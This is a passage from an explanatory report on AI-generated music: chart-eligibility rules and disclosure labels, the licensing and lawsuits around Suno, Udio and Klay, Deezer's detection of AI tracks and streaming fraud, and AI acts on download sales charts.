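Nobody has to compete for a chart place, and charts already require information from those who do, down to the barcode. Apple has also added to the pressure to disclose AI use, by making its own optional tags mandatory in less than six months. The announcement predicted that laws would require disclosure and said that the labels would help companies comply. The backers otherwise defended openness itself. Moiya McTier of the Human Artistry Campaign said that "honesty has always been the best policy", and Harvey Mason jr., who runs the Grammys, said that the scheme would let artists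 explain how they had used AI.

However, a truthful AI-Generated label makes a track ineligible for the charts under the coalition's rules, and even an AI-Assisted label might put off listeners. Canfield cites a July survey by the data company Luminate in which 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI, against 28% who were more interested.

Spotify promised in 2025 not to rank a track lower because the artist had disclosed AI use. In August 2026 it announced a separate label, "AI Personas", for artist profiles that do not represent a real person. It will recommend songs from these profiles only to listeners who ask for them, according to *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (Carman, 2026). The two policies are compatible because the 2025 promise covers how a song was made, not who the artist is. But the new policy gives the creator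 of an invented singer a commercial reason not to disclose that the singer isn't real. Spotify expected this, and plans to look for undeclared profiles with photorealistic AI-generated identities, let users report profiles they suspect, and hear appeals from artists it has mislabelled.

The industry's announcement set out no comparable checks or appeals for the two track labels. When it is unclear whether an AI drum part is "key", the person who used it makes the first decision about which label applies. That person has a strong incentive to choose AI-Assisted because a chart place is at stake.

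## Which AI music services count as authorised

The coalition's authorisation condition depends on which AI service was used to make a recording, but neither industry label names the service. As the unlicensed strings example showed, this condition affects music that people made themselves more than any other condition does. How much it affects that music depends on what "properly authorised and lawful" means, and the coalition defined neither "authorised" nor "lawful".

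### What the phrase could mean

"Authorised" most likely means that rightsholders have licensed the service, which is how Complete Music Update reads it. But a single track can have several owners, because a record company usually owns the recording while publishers and songwriters own the song. A service trained on millions of tracks would need many licences to cover them all. The coalition did not say whether a licence from one of the three major record companies is enough, whether all three must agree, or whether songwriters' permission counts too.

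"Lawful" could mean that no court has ruled against the service. A chart compiler could apply that test by reading judgments, without consulting record companies. But courts are slow, and although the major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, no American court has yet decided whether either company's training was legal.

A third possibility is that the developer had no licences but the training was lawful in the country where it took place. American law has fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026) explains that EU law lets developers mine works for data unless the owners opt out.

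The coalition wrote "authorised *and* lawful", so a chart compiler who read this strictly would require both. This would matter if Suno won its American cases, because its training would then be lawful in the United States, but Universal and Sony still would not have authorised it.

### Deals and lawsuits as of December 2026

The major labels initially opposed both services together but have since taken different approaches. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services by the end of that year. Sony has settled with neither. Klay, a newer company, signed licences with all three majors and trains only on licensed music, according to Bloomberg Law.

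In the table, a dash means that neither a licence nor a lawsuit is known.

| Rightsholder | Suno | Udio | Klay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing since 2024; second suit September 2026 | Settled and licensed, October 2025 | Licensed |
| Sony | Suing since 2024; second suit September 2026 | Suing since 2024; second suit July 2026 | Licensed |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, late 2025 | Licensed |
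| BMG | Licensed, August 2026 | – | – |
| Believe and TuneCore | Licensed, September 2026 | Licensed, by April 2026 | – |
| GEMA (German songwriters and publishers) | Won in July 2026; judgment not final | – | – |
| Koda (Danish songwriters and publishers) | Suing since November 2025 | – | – |
| SOCAN (Canadian songwriters and publishers) | Suing since September 2026 | – | – |
| Reservoir (American music company) | Suing since October 2026 | – | – |

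Suno's largest financial risk is in Massachusetts. Universal and Sony tried to add about 61,000 recordings to the 560 in their original case, but the judge refused. On 18 September the labels filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringed wilfully, so the maximum would be about $9 billion, compared with the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June.

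Suno admits that it used a program to download training audio from YouTube, and it pleads fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). On 30 October it asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge decides the fair-use question in the first. Motions that could settle that question are due in April. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the labels' claims about "stream ripping" (saving copies of music that a site only lets people stream) could weaken Suno's defence.

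American courts have disagreed about whether training other kinds of AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called training on books "spectacularly" transformative because the chatbot's output did not resemble them. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* explains the labels' argument that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it was trained on. In September an appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had copied Thomson Reuters' legal material to train an AI system, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). But that system was a legal search tool, which doesn't produce anything like a song.

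Sony's dispute with Udio is following a similar course. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reported that Sony filed a new case over 30,117 recordings after a New York judge refused to let it expand its first one.

In Germany, GEMA has won its case against Suno at first instance. It sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and entered simple prompts giving each song's title, lyrics and style. It repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and submitted the outputs that most resembled the originals. Suno argued that GEMA had deliberately steered its models towards infringement. On 31 July the Munich court disagreed, finding that the models had memorised the songs and that simple prompts could make them reproduce the songs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno is considering an appeal.

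Koda's case against Suno has moved from Copenhagen City Court to Denmark's Eastern High Court. PRS for Music, the British songwriters' society, joined the case on 3 December and added songs including "Wonderwall" and "Last Christmas" to the evidence. Boles (2026) reported in *PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* that the two societies also rely on an expert comparison, which found that a Suno track was beyond doubt a reproduction of a-ha's "Take On Me".

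SOCAN's claim concerns the songs Suno produces and streams to Canadians, not the copying done in training. A service could therefore license all its training data and still face a claim over what it generates.

### One service, different answers

Suno launched its v6 models in September and planned to retire the earlier ones. It built v6 from scratch using licensed Warner music and data from its own users, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Different readings of "authorised" give different results for Suno's old and new models, and for its rivals.

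| Test | Suno v3.5 and v4 | Suno v6 | Udio | Klay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one major has licensed it | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three majors have licensed it | No | No | No | Yes |
| No court has ruled against it | No, but the ruling is not final | Yes, so far | Yes, so far | Yes, so far |
| Training was lawful where it took place | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if all the music was licensed |

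Klay is the only service that passes every test. Suno v6 is harder to classify because members of the coalition disagree about it. Warner, BMG and Believe have licensed Suno, but Universal and Sony say it found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno acknowledges that it carried over technical lessons and information about users' preferences from its earlier models. If those models learned from Universal's recordings, v6 may have benefited indirectly from music that Warner's licence can't cover.

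BMG's agreement settled Suno's past use of its music, which a compiler could treat either as authorisation after the fact or as compensation for unauthorised use. The conditions also don't specify whether a service must be authorised when a musician uses it, when the song comes out or when the song charts. If a song is made on an older model such as v4 and released next year, whether the service counts as authorised could depend on which date the compiler uses.

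After the Munich judgment, chart compilers in different countries could reasonably disagree about whether the same Suno track is authorised. Suno trained its models in the United States, so the court applied American law to the training and rejected fair use on all four factors. German compilers therefore have a ruling that the training broke American law, although American courts have not ruled on it themselves. The Munich court also found that keeping the models on German servers infringed copyright, because the models contained memorised songs. Britain's High Court found no such memorisation in Stability AI's image generator, although that case went to appeal.

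### Walled gardens

Udio disabled downloads after settling with Universal, which made it one of the walled gardens that the major labels favour, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal*. A user could still record Udio's audio as it plays and upload the result to Spotify, but the condition on terms of service would keep the song off the charts, even if a human band had played almost all of it.

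Suno limits how many songs users can download. Since 3 September, Pro subscribers have been able to download 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers 60, with the option to buy more. Subscribers may not release a song until they have used a download on it. Free users get up to seven downloads in total and may not release any of them commercially. Premier subscribers can export without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software.

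As a result, Udio gives musicians less access to the charts than Suno, even though two majors have licensed Udio and only one has licensed Suno. Users can export songs from Suno without breaking the rules, but not from Udio. If a chart compiler accepted Warner's licence as sufficient authorisation, a singer could use a backing part from Suno v6 and the song would still be eligible for the charts, whereas the same part from Udio would disqualify it.

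Walled gardens make sense when fans can remix a star's recordings or imitate the star's voice, because the artist has good reason to want the results kept in one place. Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's chief executive, accepts them for fans who experiment with artists' work but not for artists who use AI in their own music. He prefers services that allow downloads, provided they have licences and pay artists fairly for training. The terms condition treats fans and artists alike, so any restriction a service agrees with a record company becomes a chart rule for everyone who uses the service.

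### How a compiler could learn which tool was used

The simplest method is for a chart's entry form to require suppliers to name every generative AI service used on a recording, along with the version and the type of account. Suppliers would then need accurate answers from everyone who worked on the record. A producer may have bought a drum loop without knowing that AI made it, or a guitarist may have sent in a part cleaned up with software that contains a generative model. Honest mistakes would be common, and anyone who had used an unlicensed service would have a reason to leave it out.

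Even with a truthful list, the compiler would need to know which services qualify. Complete Music Update mentions the non-profit Fairly Trained as one organisation working on the problem. It certifies AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data, or did not need permission because they owned the material or it was out of copyright. A compiler could accept its certificates without deciding copyright disputes itself. Certification would also suit a small developer that trained a model on its own recordings and has no reason to negotiate with Universal.

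A certificate covers a model, so it cannot show which model made a particular song. It also doesn't show that a service's terms allow users to release what they make, since a service could train with everyone's consent and still forbid release.

Distributors can block a song before it reaches a chart. On 30 April 2026, Believe announced that it and TuneCore were automatically blocking tracks made wholly or partly on what it called "pirate studios", including Suno. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, Believe's Ladegaillerie said that detection software could now identify the model behind a track and was "99% reliable". He thought it unlikely that the biggest rightsholders would ever license Suno's existing models.

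A little over four months later, Believe signed a licensing deal with Suno. It now accepts tracks made on Suno's new industry models but did not extend this to the older ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). The change is consistent with Believe's position that licensing is what matters. It also shows how quickly a list of approved services would go out of date, and why the list would have to name models as well as companies.

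When one distributor blocks uploads, people mostly switch to another. A review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, cited in the April article, found that more than 90% of the most popular AI tracks came from Suno and that DistroKid distributed over 75% of them. TuneCore's policy does not affect the tracks DistroKid distributes. Unless most distributors screened uploads in the same way, a chart compiler could not assume that a song on sale had passed a check.

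In August, Suno said it would add watermarks and audio fingerprints so that distributors could recognise its songs. These could provide better evidence because they would identify Suno's output without relying on the uploader's honesty. But the services most likely to fail the authorisation condition have the least reason to mark their output, since a watermark would help chart compilers exclude their users' tracks.

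### Market power and consent

Suno and Udio have long accused the major labels of using copyright to control the market. In August 2024 they argued that the lawsuits should fail because of the labels' monopolistic hold on the industry, according to Law360's summary, *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*. In October 2026 Suno again pleaded copyright misuse, the defence that an owner has stretched its rights beyond their proper limits.

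The chart condition strengthens that complaint. If a service needs licences from all three majors, each major has a veto over whether the service's users can chart. A major could withhold its licence to get a better price or to protect a rival service it has a stake in. Universal and Sony could keep songs made with Suno off the charts even if they lost to it in court. Warner has the opposite incentive, because it earns more if Suno succeeds. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, believes Warner also received shares in Suno as part of its deal.

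Defenders of the condition can reply that training on someone's music should require consent and payment. The evidence against Suno shows that this is more than a pretext. Suno admits downloading recordings from YouTube, and GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that the company ignored repeated requests to take out a licence. Reservoir accuses Suno of planning to infringe first, get ahead of competitors and settle cheaply later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026). If charts treated all services alike, a company that took music without asking would have an advantage over one that, like Klay, trained only on licensed music.

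In its complaint against Suno, Reservoir also argues that Suno's licences with Warner, BMG and Believe prove that a working market for training licences exists. Harm to a market counts against fair use, so each new licence may make it harder for Suno to defend its earlier unlicensed training and may give the remaining rightsholders more bargaining power.

Some of the licences let musicians choose whether to take part. BMG's covers only artists and songwriters who agree to take part, and Believe's covers participating artists and labels. Suno told Axios that its agreements share revenue with rightsholders, but would not disclose the terms. It is less clear whether the money reaches everyone who played on the recordings. The American musicians' union argues in its lawsuit that its contract requires the labels to pay players when they license a recording for a new use. Universal replied in August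 that the contract sets no rate for this use and asked the court to dismiss the case.

Consent is a good reason to exclude music made with services that trained on data without permission, but not to let three companies decide which services those are. Chart compilers could instead accept any service an independent certifier had approved, whether or not it had a deal with a major label. That would protect consent at least as well, because the certifier would look at all the training data, not only the part the largest companies own.

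The condition probably affects AI companies less than either side implies. More than 100 million people have used Suno, and very few of them will ever have a song near a chart. Professional musicians are more likely to change tools, because they and their labels could lose chart places by using an unauthorised service. The service's developer would still keep their subscription.

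## Detecting AI-made tracks and fake streams: the evidence from Deezer

A chart compiler that doubts suppliers' declarations about AI use can analyse the audio with software instead. Deezer has done this since January 2025 and has published its counts of AI tracks and some of its methods.

### Uploads

When Deezer started detecting fully AI-generated tracks, it found about 10,000 a day. By June 2026 it was finding nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days they outnumbered all other new music, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives the figures for the months in between.

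| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | – |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The October figure comes from a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The announcement repeats June's wording, so either growth had paused or Deezer had not updated the number.

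If the 60,000 AI tracks uploaded each day in January were 39% of uploads, about 94,000 other tracks arrived daily. The same calculation for April gives about 95,000, so over those months AI tracks added to the supply of other music rather than replacing it.

Deezer's totals are higher than its daily counts imply. It reported 13.4 million AI tracks for 2025 and more than 42 million for January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves at least 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or more than 115,000 a day, but the daily count never passed 90,000. Deezer has not explained the difference. It may have scanned older music in its catalogue as well as new uploads.

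### Listening and fraud

Few people play fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer. They account for 1% to 3% of streams, and the company classed up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent in 2025. If 15% were genuine, real listening to AI music made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the platform.

This estimate is rough because the 1–3% share is from 2026, the fraud figure is from 2025, and "up to 85%" is a maximum. If the true fraud rate were 70%, genuine listening would be twice as high, at 0.3% to 0.9%.

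Deezer also found that 8% of all streams in its catalogue were fraudulent in 2025. Based on the same figures, fake plays of AI tracks would make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, or at most about a third of the fraud. AI tracks attract far more than their share of fraud, but most fake streams on Deezer went to other music, and a manipulation rule that covers only AI recordings would miss them.

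Deezer's upload figures probably apply to other services, because distributors usually send the same tracks to many services at once. Apple Music's own count, more than a third of new uploads, is fairly close to Deezer's. The listening share is less likely to apply elsewhere, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that recommended them would probably have a higher share. The fraud rate could be higher or lower on other services, since people who run bots have reason to prefer services that catch fewer of them. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it an interest in the problem looking large, and outsiders can't use its published totals to check how it decided that a stream was fake.

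In October 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). This shows that AI music had reached many listeners, but a single track was enough for a person to be counted. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only one human track in 10,000, a library of 1,000 human songs would have about a 10% chance of containing a wrongly flagged track.

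### How a detector recognises AI audio

A music generator typically works on a compressed version of a song, then uses a component called a decoder to expand it into sound. Many decoders do this in stages, each time inserting zeros between the existing values and smoothing the result. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), from Deezer's research team, proves that inserting the zeros copies the signal's pattern of frequencies at regular intervals up the frequency range. The pattern has a strong peak at its lowest frequency, so each copy leaves a small peak.

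If one stage turns 6,000 values a second into 48,000 by putting seven zeros after each value, the copies leave peaks at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz. Later stages also copy the earlier peaks, so the number of peaks grows quickly. EnCodec, an open-source decoder, has four stages that multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2. The theory predicts 161 peaks for it.

Notes and drum hits hide the peaks at any one moment. But the notes change while the peaks stay at the same frequencies, so averaging the strength of each frequency over a whole track makes the peaks stand out. Deezer's researchers then subtract the smooth background and use a simple statistical model to judge whether the remaining peaks match those of a known generator.

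The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on what it learned. The researchers trained one decoder four times, using three different music collections, and found the peaks in the same places each time.

The Deezer researchers' detector correctly classified 99.97% of human tracks and every track from the Suno and Udio versions in its training data. It also identified nearly all tracks from two older Suno versions that it hadn't been trained on, but only 39.8% of those from a Udio version outside its training data, perhaps because Udio had changed its decoder.

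A new generator can go unnoticed until Deezer updates its detector. Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, said in Value The Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* that the company has to update the tool every day and keeps generating songs to train it. Deezer puts the tool's accuracy at 99.8%. It expects to miss about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones.

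### What happens when someone alters the audio

Deezer's researchers were among the first to warn that high accuracy scores can mislead. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, ran 25,000 real tracks through several decoders, so that each AI version had the same music as its original. A detector trained on these pairs was 99.8% accurate. But when the researchers shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, it caught only 1% to 3% of the AI tracks made with two of the most widely used decoders. It also missed many AI tracks saved in heavily compressed formats.

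The same changes barely affected the results for human tracks. The detector seemed to classify a track as human when it found no known traces of AI generation. Altering the audio therefore helps AI tracks avoid detection but seldom gets a human track flagged as AI-made. Further training on altered tracks restored the accuracy, but the researchers expected that there would always be another alteration or generator to deal with.

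Playing a track through a loudspeaker and recording it with a microphone would add echo and noise. In the same tests, echo made little difference, but with added white noise, the detector identified only 12% to 58% of AI tracks, depending on the decoder.

Researchers outside Deezer have found similar weaknesses in other detectors. *The AI music arms race* (2025) showed that resampling the audio, which discards its highest frequencies, easily fooled a commercial detector. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks. The 11 included Deezer's published method, but not the tool the company runs today. The table compares that method with one of the strongest alternatives, ResNet18, a neural network that analyzes a chart of the sound's frequencies as an image.

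| Test | Deezer's published method | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| AI tracks missed after added noise | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| AI tracks missed after pitch or timing changes | 93.6% | 11.3% |
| AI remixes of human recordings missed | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfamiliar human tracks wrongly flagged | 5.6% | Over 40% |

ResNet18 looks better in every row but the last, where it flags two in five unfamiliar human songs as AI-made. Its low miss rates would be little use to a chart compiler if it flagged human songs at that rate. These songs were uploaded before 2010, and the detectors analysed only ten seconds of each, so both may do better on complete modern releases. Deezer's method was the most reliable of all those tested on these recordings, but Liu and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect a tendency to classify tracks as human.

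*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that addresses one of these weaknesses, changes in playback speed. Speeding a song up multiplies the frequency of every peak by the same factor, so the detector slides the expected pattern along the frequency scale until it fits. On Suno v5 tracks played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed, it scored 0.986 on a measure that combines missed tracks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Deezer's earlier method scored 0.675. The new detector's score fell to 0.279 on pitch-shifted tracks. It also still needs retraining for each new generator, and Suno has since released v6.

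### What the audio cannot reveal

Canfield pointed out that AI songwriting leaves no trace in the sound when people perform the song. Software can look for typical AI wording in the lyrics, but this has had limited success.

Mixed recordings are the more serious problem for charts, because the industry's definitions depend on which parts AI performed. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) took 150 songs with separate vocal and backing tracks and passed one or both through a decoder to imitate AI audio. They then tested a detector trained only on fully human and fully AI tracks. It classed at least 97% of songs with a human singer over AI backing as fully AI-generated. When the singer was AI and the backing human, it flagged 55% of songs with the vocal at normal volume and only 12% with the vocal quiet.

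The detector is therefore weakest on lead vocals, the part the industry cares about most. An AI lead vocal makes a track ineligible under the coalition's rules, but the detector would miss nearly half of such tracks. Vocals are harder to detect because they contribute less than cymbals and other percussion to the high frequencies where the detector looks for peaks, and because they stop between lines.

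Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, reached a similar result with more instruments. They made 21,212 mixtures from 240 songs and found that AI drums and guitar were easier to detect than AI vocals and bass. A standard detector's typical score stayed near 0.05 out of 1 until AI supplied about half of the sound energy, and rose to about 0.97 when AI supplied over 90%. Because the score doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of AI, chart compilers can't read 0.5 as "half AI".

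They trained a second model to estimate the proportion of AI audio directly, and its average error was under 8 percentage points. But the estimate reflects loudness rather than creative importance, so a whispered AI lead vocal may add little to it and still determine how the track is labelled. Both teams also used human performances passed through a decoder instead of parts composed by a generator, so results could differ for real mixed songs.

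A detector can't show whether an AI service had a licence either. Deezer says its tool can identify which model made a track, which would help a chart compiler exclude services it had already judged unauthorised. Licences concern the music a developer trained on, but the peaks depend on the decoder's design. If Suno had kept the same decoder for v6 and changed only the training music, the peaks would be in the same places. The audio also can't show whether the user had a subscription that allowed release.

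### The artist whom a detector gets wrong

In April, Deezer received about 95,000 tracks a day that it did not class as AI, or 665,000 a week. To see what an error rate means in practice, suppose that people made all of them and that 20 human recordings enter a particular chart each week.

| Human tracks wrongly flagged | Errors among 665,000 weekly releases | Errors among 20 new chart entries a week |
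|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Deezer's stated maximum) | 67 | One in about ten years |
| 1% (assumed) | 6,650 | One every five weeks |
| 5.6% (Deezer's published method in the MUSEBENCH test) | 37,240 | About one a week |

At Deezer's stated error rate, a chart compiler that tested only charting songs would almost never exclude a human-made song by mistake. A 1% error rate would wrongly exclude about ten songs a year.

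A flag is also less reliable where AI music is rare, so an error rate that is acceptable for sorting uploads may be too high for removing songs from a chart. About half of Deezer's uploads are AI-generated, so even with a 1% error rate, roughly 99% of flags would be right. If only one in 100 new chart entries were AI-generated, the same detector would flag about one human song for every AI song, and about half of its flags would be wrong.

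Wrongly flagging a new band's single as AI-generated could keep it off the chart in the only week it would have charted. The band might prove its case with session files, as ARIA's procedure allows, but radio programmes and journalists would already have used the published chart. Deezer reduces errors by tagging whole albums instead of single tracks, but this helps little when an act's first release is one song.

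Detection errors may also affect some artists more than others. *Melody or Machine* (2025), a paper on another detector, warns that a detector could treat genres and vocal styles unfairly if its training data has few examples of them, and that a false label could do the most harm to smaller artists. Dugelay and colleagues recommend that a person review each case and that nobody enforce a rule on a detection score alone. Chart compilers could do this because they would have dozens of songs to check each week rather than hundreds of thousands.

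### How fake streams make money

Suppose a streaming service divides $1 million among 200 million streams in a month, so each stream earns half a cent. A fraudster sets up 100 accounts that play two-minute tracks for 22 hours a day, producing about 2 million of those streams. The fraudster collects $10,000, leaving $990,000 for everyone else. At $12 a month each, the accounts cost the fraudster $1,200.

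Two million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to 200 plays each, which is unremarkable. Fraudsters need a large supply of recordings to do this, and AI generators now provide one for very little money.

Lanternier pointed to a 2024 American criminal case that the authorities described as the first of its kind. Prosecutors accused a man of using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. That averages roughly ten thousand plays per song over several years, far too few to chart.

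Someone who wants a chart place has to concentrate the fake plays on one song in one week. Deezer's 85% figure doesn't show how often this happens. It is a share of streams, not tracks, so a minority of tracks could have received most of the fake plays, and many of those tracks may never have come close to a chart.

Under the coalition's condition, a recording must raise no "stream or chart manipulation concerns". It would be fairer for a chart compiler to judge this by evidence about the particular song than by how many streams on AI tracks are fake. Such evidence could be that a streaming service removed a large share of the song's plays that week, or that the same accounts played it around the clock. Treating every AI track as a concern would exclude every AI-Assisted song, which the coalition says it wants to allow.

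Even when a song has fake plays, the chart compiler could subtract them, as ARIA usually does, and rank the song on the rest. Deezer already leaves fraudulent streams out of its royalty payments, so it has the information needed to subtract them. Play counts alone can't show whether the artist or a rival paid for the bots.

### What services and charts do with detection

Billboard uses Deezer's tool to identify AI-generated songs on its charts, which shows that a chart publisher can check recordings without waiting for artists to label them. Identifying these songs doesn't commit Billboard to removing them.

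Streaming services have used AI detection to support increasingly strict policies. Deezer began labelling AI music in June 2025. In July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that had gone six months without a play. It also plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of the year. Qobuz, a French high-fidelity service, announced its own detection system in February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. It planned to label AI tracks and remove those that impersonated artists or were used to manipulate streams, and by August it had banned fully AI-generated music.

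On 29 June, Tidal announced that it would stop paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music, which it defined as tracks in which generative AI made every component. It would also bar this music from direct sales to fans but leave it available to play. Tidal told 404 Media that an outside partner would handle detection from 15 July (*Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*). Less than five months later, it decided to delete these tracks.

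Under that definition, one human part is enough to keep a song on Tidal. But the detector that Rigaud and colleagues tested classed nearly every song with a human singer and AI backing as fully AI-generated. If Tidal's partner uses similar software, Tidal could delete songs that its own policy allows. The same mistake would matter less for the charts, because a song with entirely AI backing already counts as AI-Generated under the industry's label.

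### Whether listeners can tell

Deezer often cites a finding that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in November 2025, playing them two AI songs and one human song and asking them to tell which was which.

The test had many participants but only three songs. Someone guessing "AI" or "human" at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If passing meant getting all three right, only 3% passed, which is worse than guessing. The chosen songs may have misled people, or Ipsos may have counted "don't know" as a failure. The result shows that some AI songs can pass as human, but three songs are too few to show how often AI music in general would fool people.

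The survey's second edition, in November 2026, again covered 9,000 people across the same number of countries. It found that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with the 57% of new subscribers who had at least one such track, but the two figures come from different groups of people.

According to Wendel, 60% also thought that fully AI-generated tracks should not appear in the major charts alongside human music, up from 52% in the first survey. Opinion was more divided about smaller uses of AI, with 45% finding it acceptable for a favourite artist to produce, mix or master tracks with it. However, 54% objected to an artist making a full track with little human involvement. These answers support the coalition's condition that a recording be substantially human made, but they don't show whether the public would also exclude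 a human band for using an unlicensed string part.

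## Breaking Rust and Eddie Dalton: AI acts on the download sales charts

Few people on Deezer play fully AI-generated music, but AI acts have done well on charts that count only purchases. Breaking Rust, an AI-generated cowboy singer, reached number one on an American download sales chart in November 2025. Eddie Dalton, an AI-generated blues singer, reached number two on a British one in spring 2026. Neither song was a national hit, though many headlines treated them as if they were. A third song, HAVEN's "I Run", was close to becoming a real hit when chart compilers in both countries kept it off their charts, though not for using AI.

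### "Walk My Walk"

Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart dated 8 November 2025 and stayed there the following week. That took roughly 2,500 downloads according to Particle News, which cites the data company Luminate, or 3,000 according to Taste of Country.

By 14 November the song had 3.6 million streams and Breaking Rust had 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). By comparison, Jackson Dean, a human singer whose single was then climbing the country radio charts, had 1.6 million, according to Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025).

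Morgan Wallen's "I Got Better", not "Walk My Walk", led Hot Country Songs, Billboard's main country chart, which counts streams and radio play as well as downloads. TIME could not find "Walk My Walk" on the daily country charts of Spotify or Apple Music.

In one week of January 2024, the number one on Hot Country Songs, by Zach Bryan and Kacey Musgraves, had 21.5 million streams in the United States alone, according to Billboard (2024). That is about six times as many as "Walk My Walk" had in roughly its first month. Yet the Bryan and Musgraves song sold only 4,000 downloads that week, so the two songs would look almost equally popular on a sales chart.

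Little is known about who made "Walk My Walk". Spotify and Apple Music list Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as its songwriter and producer, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Taylor also has credits on songs by Defbeatsai, a maker of sexually explicit AI country music. Taste of Country found nothing under Taylor's name in the databases of the songwriters' societies BMI and ASCAP, and some people doubt that Taylor exists.

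The Associated Press' *AI country hit 'Walk My Walk' built on Blanco Brown's sound* found a link to Abraham Abushmais, the listed developer of an AI music app that one of Defbeatsai's Instagram pages promoted. Abushmais had co-written songs on a 2019 album by Blanco Brown, a Black country artist whose vocal style the AI song resembles. Brown said nobody had told him about the song, and described Breaking Rust as "a white AI man with a Black voice". Abushmais did not reply to the Associated Press, and nobody has publicly explained how the makers produced the voice.

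Billboard investigated suspected AI acts itself rather than relying on their creators to declare their use of AI. It checked the acts' official pages, ran their songs through Deezer's detection tool and contacted the creators, according to *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*. It found at least six AI or AI-assisted acts that had entered its charts within a few months.

Saving Country Music's *From Bad to Catastrophic* reports that Billboard marked these acts as "virtual" but left them on the chart. On the chart dated 15 November, another AI act, Cain Walker, was at numbers 3, 9 and 11. TechRound reported that Walker was also linked to Taylor, so songs connected to one little-known name held four of the top 11 places.

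### "Another Day Old"

Eddie Dalton's "Another Day Old" reached number two on Britain's Official Singles Sales Chart, which counts downloads, CDs and vinyl but not streams. The Daily Mail reported that it was number two on "the official UK singles chart", but Complete Music Update pointed out that the song was not in the top 100 of the main singles chart that week, or in Spotify's daily top 200 for the UK.

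Bella Kay's "iloveitiloveitiloveit", which was number two on the main chart, had 4.1 million Spotify streams in Britain during the chart week. "Another Day Old" had 1.73 million worldwide in total, while Kay's had more than 177 million, about 100 times as many.

Dalton also held 11 places in the iTunes top 100 with fewer than 7,000 track sales, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Singer “Eddie Dalton” Has 11 Singles On iTunes Top 100*. That is an average of fewer than 640 sales per song.

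Dalton's creator, Dallas Little, said that Dalton was an AI act, so no detector was needed to establish it. Little is a producer in South Carolina who runs Crunchy Records, which specialises in AI-generated recordings and videos. He says he writes the songs himself, uses AI to generate the recordings and labels every social media video as AI-generated, but 101.5 The Fox reported that he also uses AI for the songwriting.

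### What a sales-chart place shows about popularity

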